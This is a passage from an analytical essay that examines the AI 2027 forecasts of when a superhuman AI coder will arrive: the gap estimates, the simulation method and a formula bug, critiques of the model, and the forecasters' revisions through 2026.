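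Price isn't quite the right measure, because the definition is about a share of the company's own compute. If competition forces a seller to cut its profit margin, the price falls but the seller can't run any more copies. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the algorithmic part of the price decline by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, then dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of this kind of progress differ by a factor of ten.

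A company's compute also grows, and 5% of a larger total runs more copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If that growth fully multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, a 900-fold increase takes about 2.6 years. The company may also start with more than one copy per engineer. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 5% of that is $2 billion. If each copy cost as much as a human engineer, at an assumed $1 million a year, that would pay for 2,000 copies. A company with 500 research engineers would then start with four copies per engineer, which shortens the 1.87 years to about 1.6.

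Most of these approaches give estimates between one and a half and three years. Lifland's interval extends to 4 years, so it covers that range, but his median of 6.9 months looks too low by a factor of about three.

### Is the list complete?

The final row covers unlisted difficulties. Its medians are 5.5 months for Lifland, 3 for Jurkovic and 14.7 for FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasoning for theirs. The reasoning printed for FutureSearch repeats its paragraphs on feedback loops word for word, and the same reasoning can't justify a second delay on top of the first.

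Schwarz later gave a different reason, which is that FutureSearch's leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty is communication among agents. People choose the research direction, but a team of agents told to "Optimize this kernel" (make a low-level program for a graphics chip run faster) must still decide which approach to try first, who does what, and how to combine their work. This problem overlaps with the parallel-projects gap, to which FutureSearch gives only 2 months, but it becomes much more serious at the cost-and-speed milestone. A single capable agent might handle several connected codebases, whereas a company with 100 engineers would have to coordinate 3,000 agents.

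Randaly's comments on AI 2027 criticize both the feedback-loops estimate and the list of gaps itself. Randaly argues that there is no particular reason to accept this set of gaps, and that it omits the one people discuss most, the ability to come up with new ideas or paradigms. Randaly also argues that forecasts of this type have a poor record, because people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires and find more gaps once AI has crossed the ones on a list.

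Lifland replied that a superhuman coder doesn't much need new ideas, that AIs can already produce them to some extent, and that it's unclear whether this skill will lag far behind the others. His argument is well supported for new research paradigms, because the definition of a superhuman coder leaves people at the company to decide which experiments to run. It is weaker for engineering, where Schwarz's kernel example calls for some invention. Later evidence supports his claim that AIs can produce new ideas. Epoch AI found that 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

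Lifland responded to the poor record by saying that it was generally clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI nowhere near a superhuman coder or general intelligence. He conceded that people once thought chess would require general intelligence, and that forecasters should treat this as a warning. RE-Bench resembles a superhuman coder's work far more than chess does, but this mainly suggests that the remaining gaps are smaller. It gives little assurance that the forecasters have identified them all.

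The final row addresses part of the objection. The medians for Lifland's four named gaps in ability, from engineering complexity to specialization, add up to 12.1 months. His lognormal for the final row, with an 80% interval of 1 to 30 months, implies a 27% chance that the unlisted difficulties take longer than that. The corresponding chance for Jurkovic is 25%. Both forecasters therefore see a real chance that the list is only half complete. Someone who accepts Randaly's reading of history would put that chance well above one in four, and neither forecaster argues for the lower number. The row is also the hardest to check in advance, because its milestone is the superhuman coder itself.

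## How the gap sizes become a date

A simulation turns the gap estimates into a date. Each run draws one value for every uncertain quantity and simulates events from there until a superhuman coder arrives. The forecast is the spread of arrival dates over many runs.

### One run of the simulation

As Lifland and Jurkovic describe it, a run has five steps:

1. Draw the date on which AI saturates RE-Bench. Lifland and FutureSearch use an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's runs from August 2025 to November 2026.
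2. Draw a size for each gap.
3. Add the sizes to get a total in 2024-months.
4. Cross that total at a pace that rises as AI helps with research, and slow the pace from 2029.
5. Subtract the lead that a company's internal models have over its public ones.

The simulation gives the gap sizes a correlation of 0.7, so if the engineering complexity gap turns out to be much larger than expected, the feedback loops gap probably will too. To produce this correlation, the simulation draws a set of correlated values from normal distributions, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the gap size at that percentile.

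The slowdown in step 4 is based on the assumption that companies can't keep raising their spending on compute so quickly, and that their research staff grows more slowly. Without help from AI, progress would fall to half its earlier pace. With AI's help it falls by less, because the model takes the geometric mean of half the pace and the pace minus 0.5. For example, a pace of 4 becomes √(2 × 3.5) ≈ 2.6.

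Step 5 is a small adjustment. The benchmark data come from public models, and the forecasters think the best internal models will be 0.25 to 6 months ahead, with a median of 1.2 months.

### What the medians add up to

The medians for all seven gaps add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the engineer Steve Newman added up the same medians and got a range of 30 to 75 months, which he described as the time needed without AI assistance or extra compute.

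Lifland at first thought Newman had quoted calendar time from the present, because the figures happened to be close to the forecast's final answers. Once Newman explained the sum, Lifland accepted it but corrected the description. A month of progress at the 2024 pace includes the growth in compute that was normal at the time. The sums leave out the speedup from AI research assistance and the slowdown after 2028, so they aren't calendar time.

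Adding up the median gaps doesn't give the median total, as Newman suspected when he called his own statistics sloppy. Lifland's median for feedback loops is 6 months, but the mean is about 21 because the distribution has a long upper tail. The medians of his six lognormal gaps add up to 24.5 months, and the means add up to 68. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the median total would equal the sum of the medians. At a correlation of 0.7, it is about 30 months.

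Lognormals fitted to FutureSearch's published intervals would have medians totaling 55 months, compared with 74.6 months for its stated medians.

Newman's larger objection is that the forecast combines many intuitive guesses and estimates few quantities in more than one way. He concludes that the final result deserves substantially less confidence than any single step. The total is certainly more uncertain than any one gap in months, but it need not be more uncertain in proportion to its size, because an overestimate of one gap can offset an underestimate of another. The 80% interval for the total of Lifland's six lognormal gaps runs from roughly 6 to 150 months, a 25-fold range, while his interval for feedback loops alone covers a 56-fold range. Newman's objection applies more strongly to the assumptions that every run of the simulation shares, such as the choice of gaps and the rule for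 how much AI speeds up research.

He also expects that, as usual, complex projects will take longer than planned. One of the AI 2027 authors replied that a correction like this would have made earlier forecasts worse. Three years before, that author's median forecast for artificial general intelligence had been around 2060, and it had since moved to about 2031.

### The speedup and its bug

The forecast attributes half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more compute. AI research assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times faster, where m is the progress multiplier, the overall pace is (m + 1)/2.

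Lifland and Jurkovic expect algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster at saturation than it was in 2024. Their median multipliers on algorithmic progress when a superhuman coder arrives are 8.5 for Lifland and 5.5 for Jurkovic. Lifland's figure gives an overall multiplier of 4.75 at that point.

Between those points, the multiplier depends on f, the fraction of the total gap that AI has already crossed. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially:

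m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^f

Here m₀ is the multiplier at the start and m₁ the multiplier at the end. But the code left out the subtraction and addition of 1:

m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^f

The authors disclosed the error in December 2025 with an example in which the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Applying both formulas to Lifland's total of 42.5 2024-months, and ignoring the slowdown after 2028, gives these results:

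| | No AI help | As intended | As coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier at the halfway point | 1 | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| Overall pace at the halfway point | 1 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| Calendar months to cross all the gaps | 42.5 | 27.6 | 22.3 |

The bug saves about five months in this simple case. In the full model it brought the median date forward by about nine months.

titotal had noticed a symptom of it earlier in 2025. He ran the coded formula backwards and found that it put the research speed of 2022 at about 0.6. That meant AI had already made research about two-thirds faster, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The intended formula can't produce this result, because its multiplier never drops below 1 however far back one goes.

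The speedup matters far more than the bug. In titotal's comparison, removing the speedup from Lifland's original simulation made the median date four years later.

Newman doubts that speedups can be so large because, under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that can't go faster limit the speed of the whole. He says this limit often starts to matter in practice at speedups as small as twofold. A defender of the forecast answered that the later AIs in the AI 2027 scenario match the best people at every part of AI research, so no slow human step remains. Newman accepted that he had misunderstood those milestones. But the answer doesn't cover the superhuman coder stage, when people still choose and prioritize the experiments and experiments still take computing time, so a multiplier of 8.5 needs more defence than this.

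### The resulting dates

A rough calculation comes close to Lifland's published simulation median of December 2028. A lognormal fitted to his saturation interval has its median around the end of 2026. Adding 22 months for the gaps and subtracting one for the internal lead gives autumn 2028. The same method gives mid-2027 for Jurkovic, whose published median was 2027.

With Lifland's multiplier, the shortcut gives early 2030 for FutureSearch, but FutureSearch's published median was 2032. The shortcut ignores the slowdown after 2028 and the long upper tails, both of which matter more when the gaps are larger.

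Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2044, and FutureSearch's from 2026 to beyond 2050. All three also gave later forecasts that allowed for factors outside the models, with medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

In May 2025 Lifland revised the simulation, drawing on suggestions from Peter Johnson. His median moved 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030. He listed the effect of each change:

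| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Allow for diminishing returns to research | 8 months later |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 4 months later |
| New schedule for growth in compute | 2 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 2 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how quickly time-horizon doublings speed up | 1 month later |
| Make an accelerating time horizon more likely at longer horizons | 1 month earlier |
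| Raise software's initial share of progress from 50% to 55% | 3 months earlier |

The effects add up to 13 months. The difference is within the noise of 5,000 runs, which Lifland estimated at a month or two for each median. Every change on the list concerns either the time-horizon trend or the speed at which AI crosses the gaps, and none alters the size of a gap.

### The saturation date

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the highest RE-Bench scores over time. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 during 2026. titotal read the simulation code and found no RE-Bench data in it. The forecasters had set the saturation dates by hand. titotal later acknowledged that the forecast page gives their intervals for those dates, but still thought the write-up implied that the curve fed into the simulation.

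The curve's 80% interval covered about a year, from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's covered more than five years. Lifland and Jurkovic explained part of the difference by saying they expected the curve to be slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

titotal also showed how much the curve depends on its assumed ceiling. When he let the fitting program choose the ceiling, it concluded that AI had almost reached its maximum score already. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach saturation. Lifland and his AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling near 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions score 1. That is a good reason to reject titotal's fit, but it leaves the saturation date dependent on the authors' guess about the ceiling.

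His more basic objection is to the later gaps, which he says are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, with no good way to validate them. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that more validation would be desirable, but said it wasn't feasible for a model that includes every important factor. They defended using judgment to adjust the data and called the model the "least bad" one. That is a reason to consult it first, but it doesn't settle how much to trust it. Lifland conceded elsewhere in the discussion that the number of freely chosen parameters is a reason for distrust, and in December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer about their reliance on intuition.

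The AI 2027 forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and said it was plausible that RE-Bench didn't belong in the model. RE-Bench was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon data.

Removing the RE-Bench saturation step would have changed the dates fairly little. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon to the 2.5 hours that Lifland expected at saturation takes 3.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, starting in March 2025, AI would reach 2.5 hours in June 2026. Lifland's median for saturation is about half a year later, and Jurkovic's is about half a year earlier.

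It is unclear whether any AI has since averaged 1.5 under the original rules, which limit cost and forbid advantages the humans didn't have, such as internet access. The last score that Lifland and Jurkovic give is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored about 97%, but that was on METR's pass/fail scoring, where an AI passes by matching the human experts' average score. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, so an AI could pass nearly every time and still be well short of 1.5.

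### The model that replaced the gaps

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which has no RE-Bench step and no list of gaps. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

The model relates METR's time horizon to "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. The chosen horizon now has to account for everything the gaps described separately. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

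The new model still produces a date for a superhuman coder. With Lifland's median parameters, that date is December 2031. The authors compared it with the time-horizon model of April 2025, which gave January 2027 if the doublings sped up. They attribute the five-year difference to four causes:

- about two years to a smaller speedup from AI research assistance before the superhuman coder arrives;
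- about one year to slower growth in compute and staff;
- about one year to treating the compute needed for experiments as a limit on research;
- about one year to new parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend.

The two-year item includes both the bug and the earlier failure to allow for diminishing returns. So the authors moved their date by years mainly by changing their view of how fast AI research will go, without having to conclude that real engineering work was harder than they had thought.

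### The forecasts in 2026

During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, back towards the original ones. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, further data had raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

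In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reduced the model's reliance on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They were unsure what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer coding uplift as a measure, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

In a simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. After the forecasters combined all their methods and adjusted the results by judgment, their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

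A company can at least try to measure uplift by checking how much faster its engineers work, whereas nobody could test whether an AI had crossed the feedback-loops gap. The measurements are still poor. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

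Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

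All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their new date is earlier than two of the three August medians for an Automated Coder, even though this milestone is beyond full automation of coding.

The old gaps model gives a similar answer with the new figure. An overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4. With the corrected formula and the example multipliers, AI reaches 2.4 when it has crossed about 61% of the total gap. The rest of Lifland's 42.5 2024-months would then take a little over six months, which puts a superhuman coder in mid-2027. But this calculation infers AI's abilities from the speed of research, using a relationship that the forecasters guessed.

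*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons for caution about the November update. First, METR's findings concern automating AI research, and don't show that AIs able to do this will soon surpass experts in every other field. This is relevant to the authors' forecasts of a 35–65% chance of more general AI before 2028, but not to when a superhuman coder arrives. Second, more compute for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7, and Anthropic's models may have crossed fewer of the gaps than its pace of progress suggests.
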